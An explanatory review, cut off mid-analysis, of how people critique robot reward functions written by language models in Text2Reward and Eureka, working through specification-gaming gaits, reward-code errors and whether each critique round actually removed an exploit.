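# Human critique of robot rewards written by language models: which exploits it catches and which it misses

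## How language models write robot rewards and where a person's critique enters

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. At each moment, the robot's controller, called the policy, takes in measurements such as joint angles and speed and chooses an action. A piece of code called the reward function then scores that moment, and these scores are the only information the policy gets about what the task is. A learning algorithm runs thousands of attempts, usually in a physics simulator, and adjusts the policy to raise the total score per attempt.

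Specialists used to write reward functions by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them from a plain English instruction and a description of the simulator. In some of these systems, a person, the reviewer, then watches videos of the trained robot and says what is wrong with its behavior, and the model rewrites the reward. One cycle of training, watching and rewriting is a critique round. Researchers hope the reviewer will catch a robot that scores well without doing its job. No known study has tested this directly, by planting faults in this process and counting how many the reviewers caught, so the evidence must come from experiments with other aims.

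### A reward is a stand-in for the task

The most faithful reward is often the simplest one, which gives 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it did not. This *sparse* reward is hard to learn from. An arm that moves at random may never stack one cube on another, and while every attempt scores zero, the scores give the learning algorithm no way to rank them. Designers therefore write *dense* rewards, which give credit at every moment for signs of progress, such as a shrinking distance between the hand and the cube. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as a manual search for a reward function that produces both good performance on the real task and fast learning.

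One kind of dense reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If $\Phi(s)$ measures how promising a state $s$ is, the designer can add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. The robot loses by retreating from the cube whatever it gained by approaching it, so going back and forth earns nothing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, do not require their language model to use this form, and they note that its rewards therefore carry no such guarantee. Bonuses that repeat at every step are riskier, because a policy can collect more of them by prolonging the attempt.

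A small example shows how a sensible-looking reward goes wrong. Suppose a designer wants a two-legged robot to walk, and writes

$$r = v - c\,e$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $e$ is energy use and $c$ is a weight that the designer has to pick. Standard simulated running tasks use a close relative of this, with a bonus for staying up. Suppose too that the robot can do only three things, with these invented numbers:

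| Behaviour | Speed | Energy | Reward at c = 0.1 | Reward at c = 0.22 | Reward at c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 1.0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| Scrambling on its belly | 1.2 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | −0.3 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy with the highest reward scrambles along on its belly when the weight on energy, $c$, is low and stands still when it is high. Walking earns the highest reward only if $c$ is between 0.2 and 0.25, a range that can't be inferred from the instruction "walk forward". Scrambling and standing still are both exploits because they earn the highest reward available without doing what the designer meant. In both cases, the learning algorithm has worked correctly. Google DeepMind (2020), which uses the term specification gaming, also blames the misspecified task rather than the algorithm.

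A robot may also stand still because training failed, even when the reward favors walking. At $c = 0.22$, walking is worth the most, but the algorithm may never find a gait. Video can't distinguish this robot from the one that stands still at $c = 0.3$, but comparing the scores that walking and standing would earn under the same code can. If walking scores higher, training fell short; if it doesn't, the reward is at fault. Wang and colleagues automate a rough version of this check. Their system flags a run when the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking, and switch it off for running tasks, which have no yes-or-no success to compare with the reward.

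A person's critique sometimes adds a requirement that the instruction left out. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is told to open a cabinet and may pull on the edge of the door instead of the handle. This opens the cabinet as requested, but the person objects because it can damage the furniture and the robot, and so adds the requirement "Use the door handles." Doing a task in an unacceptable way also counts as gaming the reward, so whether this case is an exploit or an incomplete instruction depends largely on whether the requirement was obvious from the start.

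### The critique loop

A critique loop starts when a person types an instruction. The system gives the language model this instruction and a description of the simulator, including the state variables that reward code may use, such as torso height or a cube's position. Text2Reward provides the description as a condensed Python outline, while Eureka, a system from the same year, uses extracts of the simulator's source code. The model writes a reward function, the system runs the code to find errors, and a learning algorithm trains a policy with that function.

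The system then records runs of the policy, called rollouts. The reviewer watches one or more of them and writes a comment, which the system sends back to the language model with a request for a better reward. The system trains a new policy with the new code, and the cycle repeats. In Text2Reward's experiments, the reviewer saw the video and a learning curve but no code, because the system is meant for people who cannot program.

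A person's comment affects the policy only by changing the reward code that scores it. "Keep your body off the ground" has no effect until the language model turns it into arithmetic on a state variable, such as a penalty whenever torso height drops below half a metre. The size of that penalty also has to be right relative to every other term in the reward.

### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state the underlying problem formally, borrowing a definition that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto published in 2010. It has four parts. The world model $M$ consists of the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which actions change states. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions that the designer could write. The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a trained policy. The task score $F$,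 which Eureka calls the fitness function, takes a policy and returns a number for how well it does the real task. The designer's problem is to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

An exploit is a policy that scores well on $R$ and badly on $F$. If $F$ exists and is correct, a computer can detect the exploit by itself and discard the reward.

Ma and colleagues point out that $F$ may be missing, or may not match what people want. A person can then take its place, and the formula changes. The reviewer does not receive the policy. The reviewer receives $k$ videos of rollouts $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$ and returns a comment, which the language model uses to write the next reward:

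$$h = H(\mathrm{video}(\tau_1), \dots, \mathrm{video}(\tau_k)), \qquad R_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{instruction}, M, R, h)$$

Replacing $F$ with $H$ helps because a comment can name the limb that moves wrongly, whereas a bare score doesn't show why a reward works or fails. But $F$ was correct by definition and could grade any number of candidates overnight. $H$ depends on which runs the reviewer saw, what the camera captured and what the reviewer happened to know. No later check will catch an exploit that gets past $H$ unless someone also keeps a task score.

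### Trial and error, before and after 2023

Judging rewards by eye is older than the language models. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function within the past year, half of them most recently for a robot. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, 15 by plotting a performance measure and only six by plotting the reward itself. (The Eureka paper also cites this survey for the claim that 89% of practitioners called their rewards sub-optimal. The published counts do not give that figure: four of the 24 reported no suboptimal behaviour, which leaves 83%.)

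Seven of the 24 respondents had seen an agent use a loophole in the reward and had closed it. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance levelled off too low, which is closer to ordinary failure at the task than to an exploit. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, so it misses any loopholes the respondents didn't notice.

The November 2026 survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) dates the handover of this work to language models to 2023, and the first system it lists is Language to Rewards. In that system, which Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built at Google DeepMind, GPT-4 did not write a reward from scratch. It set the numbers in a fixed menu of terms:

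$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures the gap between a quantity in the simulator and a target $\psi_i$, for example the torso's actual height minus the desired height. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. GPT-4 first described the desired motion in words, following a template, and then converted the description into targets and weights. A planner computed the movements in real time without training a policy, so the user could see the effect of a correction almost immediately. On 17 simulated tasks, the system reliably completed 90%, compared with 50% for a baseline that combined ready-made skills in sequence.

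Yu and colleagues demonstrated user corrections by teaching a four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions. Once the robot was up on its hind legs, the user said that the front paws did not need to be at any particular height, and then asked for a moonwalk. The robot did something else, so the user explained that it should walk backward at 0.5 metres per second while its feet swing as if they were moving forward. These corrections removed an unnecessary constraint and clarified what "moonwalk" meant. None of them caught an exploit, and a single demonstration can't establish a success rate.

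In the same experiments, some rewards failed without being exploited. Without the step that describes the motion in words, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out any reward for bringing the hand to the handle, so the robot had the right goal but no guidance toward it.

In Text2Reward and Eureka, the language model writes free-form reward code instead of choosing from the fixed menu, and a fully trained policy replaces the planner. This made harder skills possible but slowed each round of critique, because a policy has to train before anyone can see what a reward does. Many more methods have appeared since then. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several under equal feedback and training budgets. In that comparison, a combination of a few simple design choices beats the published methods.

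### Four conditions for removing an exploit

For a critique round to remove an exploit, four things have to go right:

1. The exploit occurs in a rollout that the reviewer is shown.
2. It is visible there.
3. The reviewer recognises it as a fault and says so.
4. The rewritten code removes it without restoring an old fault.

The list follows the path from policy to video to comment to new code. It is a convenient way to sort cases, not an established theory, and nobody has measured how often each step succeeds. Small losses would compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier steps had succeeded, a round would remove about 41% of exploits.

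Faults that appear only in some circumstances are the most likely to be absent from the videos. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer never considered lava. The reward takes arbitrary values there, so the robot may drive straight in, although every video from familiar ground would look fine. Booth and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write rewards for a simple grid game. The agent must drink before it can eat, and the food and water sit in different corners. When those corners were adjacent, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were opposite. Under one participant's reward, the best policy in the opposite-corner layout was to stay by the water. Each trained agent had a single random layout, so a participant who drew an easy one could replay the agent and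 see nothing wrong.

Reviewers are also limited by what they can see. Reward code works on exact quantities, but a reviewer has only a flat picture, which in the walking example doesn't show energy use at all. Automated judges have trouble recognizing when a picture is inadequate. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of them on videos of real robots, and none signalled that the decisive camera view was missing. People may well be better at noticing this.

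A reviewer sometimes has to know the robot to recognize an exploit. The planner in Language to Rewards found fast, dexterous movements that scored well in simulation but that existing hardware could not perform. A reviewer unfamiliar with the robot might have mistaken these movements for skill, but Yu and colleagues knew the robot and added a penalty on quick motions of the hand and joints.

The language model's rewrite of the reward can fail even after a perfect comment. Suppose a reviewer complains that the belly-scrambling robot at $c = 0.1$ thrashes and wastes energy. The obvious edit is to raise $c$, but at 0.3 the robot stands still, which may be a fault that an earlier round had fixed. Subtracting 0.5 whenever the torso is low works better because it cuts the reward for scrambling to 0.2 and leaves the reward for walking at 0.6. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026)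 describes each added term as a new surface for the policy to exploit. *MLREF* (2026) more cautiously reuses reward modules.

People also judge behaviour differently from the way a learning algorithm uses reward. Booth and colleagues observed that 83% of their experts set rewards by asking how good each situation was in itself, but the algorithm adds up reward over time. One expert reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and scored the situations accordingly. The best policy under that reward was to keep drinking water indefinitely.

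## Text2Reward: critique of a cube-stacking arm and a robot told to lie down

Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues released in September 2023, includes two experiments on human critique. A simulated arm had to stack one cube on another, and a four-legged robot had to lie down. Both experiments are small, but the appendix prints the comments on the cube task next to the code that GPT-4 changed in response, so readers can check the effect of each comment.

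### How the system asks for a reward

The prompt first gives GPT-4 the usual parts of a reward for an arm: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, and a penalty on large actions. It then gives a Python outline of the simulator, which somebody who knows the simulator has to write. For the stacking task, the outline lists two cubes and a robot. The robot has a gripper position and a function that checks whether it is holding a given object, and each cube has a function that checks whether it is still. The prompt also includes helper functions for distances and rotations, and advice to write the reward in stages, with nested conditions.

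Text2Reward has a zero-shot version and a few-shot version, which despite its name adds only one worked example to the prompt. The system searches a library of instructions paired with working reward code and adds the pair whose instruction is most similar to the new one. The researchers removed the expert's answer to the task itself so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

The system then runs the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 until the code works. Xie and colleagues read 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot rewards written without this step and found that 87% and 90%, respectively, ran correctly. Adding the step brought the error rate close to zero. But it catches only code that crashes, so a reward that runs but favours the wrong behaviour still goes to training.

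Without human critique, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 arm tasks from the ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld benchmarks. The researchers tried critique on cube stacking because the arm did not reliably learn that task from a single draft of the reward.

### What the reviewer sends back

The feedback form has one space for what the robot does now and another for what should improve. GPT-4 receives both texts, its previous code, and a request to identify missing or wrong steps. Training a policy on a ManiSkill2 task took between half an hour and ten hours, and a reviewer had to wait that long to see whether a comment had worked.

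Text2Reward illustrates this step with two examples that are not experimental results. One is a hypothetical comment about using a cabinet's handles. It would have added little to GPT-4's actual rewards for that task, since both printed drafts already reward the gripper for getting close to the handle. The other, in the paper's opening diagram, is a user's request that the robot keep a chair standing. The actual instruction for the chair task already included this requirement, and both printed drafts penalise tilting.

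### Stacking the cubes

The arm was instructed to put cube A on cube B, finishing with A on top, still, and no longer in the gripper. Text2Reward took three drafts from each version of the prompt and ran two critique rounds. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% when the prompt included a retrieved example, and much less when it didn't.

Three drafts per version is a small sample. The experiment also did not test how much GPT-4 improved when it revised its code without a comment, so part of the gain may come from having a second and third try.

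The appendix prints one complete sequence. The first draft pays 5 points per step when A rests on B and the gripper has let go. Otherwise it pays

$$r = g + h\,(1 + p)$$

where $g$ rises to 1 as the gripper nears cube A, $h$ is 1 if the arm is holding A and 0 if not, and $p$ rises to 1 as A nears its place on B. An arm that holds the cube in place on B therefore gets about 3 points per step.

After training, the reviewer reported that the arm stacked the cube but did not let go, and wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." GPT-4 changed the code, and the new policy succeeded only some of the time. The second comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably." The table gives the approximate reward per step under each version of the code, calculated from the printed functions.

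| Situation | First draft | After first comment | After second comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying A, far from B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Holding A in position over B, still moving | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Holding A still on B | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A at rest on B, gripper open | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The first draft of the reward already gave the highest score for releasing the cube. The arm that kept holding the cube scored 3 points when it could have scored 5, so training had settled on a worse behaviour than the reward allowed, and the arm wasn't exploiting the reward. Ambiguity wasn't the cause either, because the instruction mentioned releasing the cube and the code checked for it. On video, though, the arm looks just like one that is exploiting a bonus for holding things.

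This classification assumes that an attempt continued after the arm succeeded. If success ended the attempt, letting go would earn 5 points once, while holding on would earn 3 per step, for a total of about 20 or 60 points with the paper's discount factors of 0.85 and 0.95. Holding on would then be an exploit. The arm's later behavior suggests that attempts did continue. The first revision would have given holding on an even larger advantage if success ended the attempt, yet the arm began to let go.

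The first comment worked because it led GPT-4 to widen the reward gap between holding the cube and letting go from 2 points to 5. GPT-4 also added a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube, but put it in a branch that runs only while the arm is holding the cube, so it could never be awarded. The same line also included a penalty of 3, which did take effect but applied at the wrong moment, when the arm had brought the cube into position and the cube was still moving. This may be why the second policy was unreliable, although nobody tested it.

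The second revision happened to remove the penalty. GPT-4 rewrote the release bonus with an extra check on how far the gripper was open, but the program now returns before reaching those lines. GPT-4 also added up to 1 point for moving an empty gripper towards the top of cube B, which has nothing to do with the task. An arm could in principle collect that point without picking up a cube, but this is harmless here because carrying the cube earns more points. A reviewer who never sees the code can't know about these changes, though in this case the reviewer didn't need to.

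No one needed a video to detect the failure. Hao Su Lab's ManiSkill2 documentation defines success at this task as one cube resting stably on the other and out of the gripper, and a computer can check both conditions. The reviewer helped by identifying which step was going wrong.

### Why the first draft mattered

Xie and colleagues report that feedback helped less when the first draft was poor. Few-shot drafts usually divided a task into stages such as approach, grasp and lift, while zero-shot drafts tended to add all the terms together. The researchers suggest that future systems write the stages first and fill in the detailed terms afterwards.

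Text2Reward tested the value of stages separately by deleting the stage conditions from expert-written rewards while keeping the terms. The stripped rewards did about as well as zero-shot ones on three easier tasks but failed on three harder ones. Pushing a chair shows the same pattern. The project page labels the zero-shot attempt a failure, while the few-shot reward solved the task consistently.

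A comment like "release the cube" is easy to add to a staged reward because GPT-4 only has to adjust the last stage. In a plain sum, all the other terms are active at every moment and can outweigh the new one. This plausibly explains the result, but the experiment did not test it separately.

### The robot that lay down the wrong way up

The second experiment used the Ant, a simulated robot with four legs, and the instruction "Control the Ant to lie down." The printed zero-shot reward is

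$$r = -z - 0.1\,|v|^2 - 0.01\,|a|^2$$

where $z$ is the height of the torso, $v$ is its velocity and $a$ is the set of joint torques. The robot does best by being low, still and relaxed. No term mentions which way up it is.

The user watched the result and commented that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and Xie and colleagues report that the new policy did what the user wanted. They give no success rate, and the appendix does not include the revised code.

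This comment resolved an ambiguity in the instruction. A robot on its back is lying down, so the first policy had done what the instruction asked, but the user had a preference it didn't state. The fault was very easy to see. The simulator also tracks the torso's orientation, so GPT-4 could express the comment in the reward code.

The same paper counts the Ant's lying down as a success in another experiment. The researchers watched 100 rollouts for each of six movement tasks, using policies trained on zero-shot rewards without feedback, and agreed among themselves which had succeeded. They judged 98% of the lying-down rollouts successful. They do not explain whether a robot had to be a particular way up to pass.

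All six success rates, which range from 94% to 100%, come from this kind of viewing, because the tasks had no expert reward or separate task score. The back flip by the Hopper, a one-legged robot, shows why a second measure would help. Its printed reward function rewards fast movement of the foot joint in either direction and forward travel. It penalises backward travel ten times as heavily as it rewards forward travel, and no term measures the rotation of the torso. A robot that stayed upright and twitched its foot might score well. The researchers judged all 100 rollouts to be successful back flips. They may be right, since a flip is easy to recognise, but the paper has no other measure that would show whether they were too generous.

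### Can people who don't program steer the reward?

Xie and colleagues say that people who cannot program can use their feedback step, but in the experiments they acted as the users themselves. Although they looked only at the video and the learning curve, they already knew how rewards work. One of their requests, "Please write denser reward", doesn't describe a fault in the robot's movement, and someone who had never trained a robot would be unlikely to think of it.

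By contrast, anyone could have made the comments about releasing the cube and turning the torso over. They make the claim believable for faults that are obvious on screen and easy to put into words. They also relied on earlier expert work. A specialist had written the simulator description, and the successful stacking runs started from a retrieved example of expert code.

Two of the three comments addressed an ordinary failure, and the third addressed an ambiguous instruction. None removed an exploit, so the experiments support using critique to repair and clarify rewards but leave open how well it works against gaming. Of the four conditions set out earlier, only GPT-4's rewriting was in doubt, because the faults were visible on screen and the reviewers noticed them.

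### A door reward without its last stage

The closest thing to a shortcut in the paper is in the cabinet-door task, where nobody gave feedback. The expert reward has a final stage that penalises movement once the door is open and gives a bonus when it is nearly still. The few-shot reward omits this stage. Once the door passes its target position, the robot gets the same bonus whether the door is at rest or still swinging. Xie and colleagues found that policies learned faster with this reward than with the expert one, which they attribute to the task being simpler without the final stage.

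GPT-4 was told that the task was finished when the door's position exceeded the target, so it had not overlooked anything in its instructions. The benchmark is stricter, requiring the door to be at least 90% open and also static, according to Hao Su Lab. The learning curves plot success rates, and the researchers kept the benchmark's default settings, so a door that never stopped moving should have counted as a failure.

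The policies must therefore have brought the door to rest fairly often without any reward for doing so. Friction and damping in the hinge, which the simulator varies from run to run, could explain this. The robot could have exploited the reward by flinging the door open and letting it swing, but the success rates suggest that it did not depend on this. The same reward might work less well on a cabinet with a looser hinge.

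A viewer would probably have commented on a door that banged against its stop, but might not have objected to one that drifted slowly after opening, especially if the viewer had read only the instruction to open it. Text2Reward describes the robot as finishing "in a slightly different manner" and counts this in the reward's favour, which suggests that the researchers, at least, did not mind the difference.

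Text2Reward's account of the door task is not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the same analysis, it says the few-shot reward lagged behind the zero-shot one because it had no term for the door's change in position, but the printed few-shot reward has such a term. The explanation may refer to another draft, but the mismatch makes the paper's explanations of why one reward beat another less dependable than its learning curves. The zero-shot reward does include a bonus for stillness, but it applies at every moment, so a door that nobody has touched gets the bonus too.

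Turning on a tap raises a similar question about how the robot should do the task. The few-shot reward function rewards turning the handle only when the gripper is holding it, but the zero-shot one rewards any turning. The researchers observed that the zero-shot version made success easier because the robot could push the handle with one side of the gripper. The benchmark's test checks only whether the handle has turned far enough. Pushing a tap is fine in most kitchens, so whether this counts as an exploit depends on a preference that neither the instruction nor the test specifies.

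### Later runs with newer models

These results come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like the release bonus that could never take effect. Later researchers have rerun Text2Reward with some newer models, but as a baseline for their own methods.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write a measure of progress and rewards changes in that measure, using a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In experiments with GPT-4o and five random seeds each, this method nearly always succeeded on two long tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included Text2Reward with DeepSeek-V3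 in a study of 35 tasks. Its own method has the language model choose the terms of the reward and a numerical optimiser set their weights. This might have helped with a problem like the misplaced penalty in the stacking code, but only if the penalty had a weight to tune.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human reviewer with an automatic evaluator. No known study has repeated the cube or Ant experiment with a newer model and measured what a person's comments add.

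## Eureka: four rounds of critique on a running humanoid

Text2Reward's comments repaired ordinary failures and cleared up a vague instruction. Eureka, which came out a month later, comes closest in this literature to showing a reviewer remove a series of exploits. A simulated humanoid had to run, and the reviewer objected in turn to jumping, waddling and hopping. The appendix prints all four comments and all five versions of the reward code, so readers can check whether the code did what GPT-4 intended.

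### The automatic search

Eureka normally works without a reviewer. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards at a time. The system trains a policy with each one and selects the reward whose policy has the highest task score, $F$. GPT-4 receives that reward and a text summary of how training went, called the reward reflection, then writes 16 more. After five iterations, the system returns the best reward. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, generating up to 400 candidates for each task.

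The reflection lists the value of every reward term at intervals during training, next to the task score. In one published example, a pair of robot hands had to throw and catch an object, and the term for the object's orientation stayed between 2.16 and 2.27 throughout training. GPT-4 rewrote the term, following advice in Eureka's prompt that the learning algorithm can't improve a flat term as written. When Ma and colleagues reduced the reflection to the task score alone, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

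The automatic version beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but it optimizes only what $F$ measures. For the humanoid, the instruction was to run as fast as possible, and $F$ was the distance covered at each step. A robot that leaps like a frog scores as well as one that runs at the same speed, so the search would not reject it for its gait.

### A person writes the reflection

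In the human-feedback mode, GPT-4 writes one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaces the automatic reflection. Ma and colleagues kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that they would not require expertise. They published one such dialogue, with no repeats.

Both changes have drawbacks. With a single candidate per round, a revision replaces the previous reward even if it is worse, and the reviewer has no other policy to compare it with. (In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues have the language model write a set of rewards each round.) The five functions in the dialogue also return only a total reward and a signal to end the attempt, so there are no longer separate readings to show which terms were active.

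The table lists the terms that changed, using GPT-4's own descriptions. Every version also rewards forward speed, penalizes energy use and joints at their limits, and ends the attempt if the robot tips over.

| Term | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for alternating legs | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty for both feet off the ground | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
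| Bonus for an upright torso | – | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Penalty for a low torso | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Bonus for torso height | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Penalty for using the legs unequally | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Penalty for turning fast | – | – | – | yes | yes |

### From squat jumps to hopping

The robot trained on version 1 moved forward in a way that the reviewer said "resembles forward squat jump". The reviewer asked for running, and GPT-4 responded with bonuses for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for jumping.

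The next robot produced a "duck walk". The reviewer wrote that "the legs are indeed alternating but the torso is very low" and asked for upright running. Version 2's bonus for being upright measured how closely the torso's axis lined up with the vertical, regardless of the torso's height, so a robot could waddle in a deep squat with a straight back and still get the full bonus.

NVIDIA's hand-written reward for the humanoid task, reproduced in the robot-learning library Rofunc, ends the attempt as soon as the torso drops below a set height. All five of GPT-4's functions receive that height as an input, `termination_height`, but none of them uses it. Instead, they end the attempt when the torso leans more than about 41 degrees from vertical. The published material doesn't give the height limit, so it's unclear whether enforcing it would have stopped the duck walk.

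Version 3 doubled the bonus for a vertical torso, which could do little for a robot whose back was already straight. Its other two changes addressed the actual fault. Whenever the torso was below one metre, the code replaced the reward accumulated for that step with −1. It then added the torso's height, in metres, for every robot. Ignoring the leg term and the small penalties, version 2 gives 5 points per step to a robot moving at 4 metres per second, whether its torso is at 1.3 metres or 0.9. Version 3 gives the taller robot 7.3 and the lower one −0.1.

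This is the best reward edit in the dialogue. GPT-4 found the right state variable and made the penalty large enough that extra speed could not offset it. The new robot hopped forward on one foot instead of waddling.

The reviewer reported the hopping and asked again for upright running. In version 4, GPT-4 added penalties for using the legs unequally and for turning fast. Its output described a larger bonus for an upright torso, but the multiplier stayed at 2. GPT-4 also dropped both height terms, so the tall robot and the low robot would again earn the same reward.

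The fourth comment is about the reward function, not the robot's movement. The reviewer pointed out that the new function had lost the penalty for a low torso and asked, "could you just add it back in?" GPT-4 restored the penalty in version 5, where the dialogue ends.

It is hard to tell whether these gaits were exploits. They all covered ground, which was most of what the reward measured, but none was what the reviewer wanted. If upright running would have been faster than squat jumping, version 1 already favoured running and training had simply converged on an inferior gait. The duck walk is the strongest candidate for an exploit, because version 2 gave the full "upright" bonus to a posture that the bonus was supposed to prevent. Even there, a tall run might have scored higher by being faster. The paper gives no speeds for the intermediate robots, so readers can't compare what each gait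 earned.

### How a repaired fault came back

Version 4 restored an old fault, which violates the last of the four conditions for removing an exploit. GPT-4 writes out the whole function each time, and nothing in the procedure flags a line it leaves out. The comment about hopping did not mention height, so a rewrite could satisfy it completely while allowing the duck walk again.

The original complaint was probably still in GPT-4's context when it dropped the penalty. When GPT-4 restored the penalty, it wrote that this would discourage the "duck walk", a phrase that appears in neither version 4 nor the comment on it, so the earlier part of the conversation must still have been there. To save space, Eureka normally gives GPT-4 only the latest reward and its reflection, which can remove the reason for an older line, but that probably doesn't explain the lost penalty here.

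The reviewer asked for only one of the two missing terms, and GPT-4 restored that penalty but not the height bonus. The bonus's absence may not matter much. The penalty covers all heights below one metre, and above that the bonus had differed by only a few tenths of a point between a slight crouch and a tall posture, while the speed reward was several points. Nobody tested whether leaving out the bonus made a difference. The reviewer may have noticed its deletion and thought it unimportant, or may have missed it.

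The dialogue also doesn't record how the robot trained on version 4 moved. It might have gone back to waddling, or it might have run well, since a policy can stand tall without a reward for it. If it ran well, a reviewer who saw only video, as in Text2Reward, would have had no reason to object, and the penalty would have stayed missing until a later training run produced the low posture again.

### Checking the code against its comments

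Most Eureka rewards refer to quantities by name, such as `fingertip_pos`. The functions in this dialogue instead look up many of their measurements by position, counting from 0, in an unlabelled list of 108 numbers per robot, so GPT-4 had to know what each position held.

Ma and colleagues print the code that assembles the list, and Rofunc's copy has the same blocks in the same order. The humanoid has 21 joints, so readers can count the indices from the code. The list contains, in order, 12 torso readings (indices 0 to 11), 21 joint positions (12 to 32), 21 joint speeds (33 to 53), 21 joint forces (54 to 74), 12 foot-sensor readings (75 to 86) and the 21 most recent actions (87 to 107). The next table compares this layout with GPT-4's code.

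| Purpose, according to GPT-4 | Positions used | What the layout has there |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1 | First component of the torso's local velocity |
| Low torso, torso height | 0 | Torso height |
| Upright torso | 10 | Alignment of the torso with the vertical |
| Fast turning | 4–6 | The torso's rate of turning, multiplied by a scale factor |
| Joints at their limits | 12–31 | Positions of 20 of the 21 joints |
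| Alternating legs, unequal legs | 12 and 13 | Positions of the first two joints |
| Both feet off the ground | 54 and 55 | Forces at the first two joints |

GPT-4 found the torso readings correctly. The trouble begins with the limbs.

Positions 54 and 55 are not foot readings, which start 21 places later. An outdated note in the source file omits the block of joint forces, which would put the first foot reading at position 54. GPT-4 may have learned this older layout somewhere, but the extract that Ma and colleagues print does not include the note.

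The term would not have worked under the old layout either. According to *Force Sensors*, a page of the simulator's manual, each sensor returns six numbers, three for force and three for torque. The humanoid's first sensor is on the right foot, so the first two numbers would both describe that foot and not the left.

The arithmetic has a separate fault. The simulator trains many copies of the robot at once, and the code adds up zero readings without specifying that each robot should have its own total. If $f_{j,1}$ and $f_{j,2}$ are the two readings for robot $j$, and there are $N$ robots, every robot loses

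$$p = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big( \mathbf{1}[f_{j,1} = 0] + \mathbf{1}[f_{j,2} = 0] \big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A robot in mid-jump and a robot standing still pay the same amount at the same moment, so the penalty can't single out the jumper. Each robot's own behaviour contributes at most 2 to a sum over all of them.

The sum was probably close to zero most of the time, because joint forces in a moving robot are rarely exactly zero. The robots learned to move forward, which supports this. If many readings had been zero, a robot would have received a large penalty for every step it stayed upright, but only one fixed penalty for falling, which ended the attempt. The best policy would then have been to fall over at once.

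The penalty could have done more harm if it had been applied to real foot contacts. Running, unlike walking, includes moments when both feet are in the air, and the penalty would have discouraged them. Because the code counts each zero reading separately, it would also have penalized the robot for lifting even one foot, which would have pushed it towards shuffling.

**The legs.** Write $a$ and $b$ for the readings at positions 12 and 13. The simulator rescales joint positions so that −1 and 1 are the ends of each joint's range. The bonus for "alternating leg movements" is

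$$|a - b|$$

Alternation is a pattern over time, but this formula is computed from a single moment, so it rewards any difference between the two joints, including one that never changes. The bonus averages 1.27 per step if the joints swing through their whole range in opposite directions in a smooth wave, but it is 1.96 if they freeze at 0.98 and −0.98. Joint speeds, which were available in the same list, would have worked better. The product of two matching hip speeds, with its sign reversed, is positive when the legs move in opposite directions and zero when they are still.

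Version 4 then subtracted $|a + b - 1|$, the distance between the sum of the two readings and 1, for "not using both legs equally". When the two joints are in identical positions, the two terms together give at most 0, and only when both readings are 0.5. The frozen split still gets 0.96. The terms meant to encourage equal use of the legs therefore reward a fixed, lopsided pose more than identical joint positions.

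This could explain the hopping only if positions 12 and 13 are matching joints on the two legs, which a robot holds differently when it hops on one foot. It is doubtful that they are. The layout confirms that they are the first two joints, but the source file doesn't name them. In a related humanoid for the MuJoCo simulator, which Ma and colleagues used in another experiment, the waist joints come first. Debian's *humanoid.xml*, another MuJoCo model, also lists waist joints before the hips, because the legs hang from the pelvis. If NVIDIA's humanoid follows the same order, the "alternating legs" bonus rewards a bend or twist at the waist.

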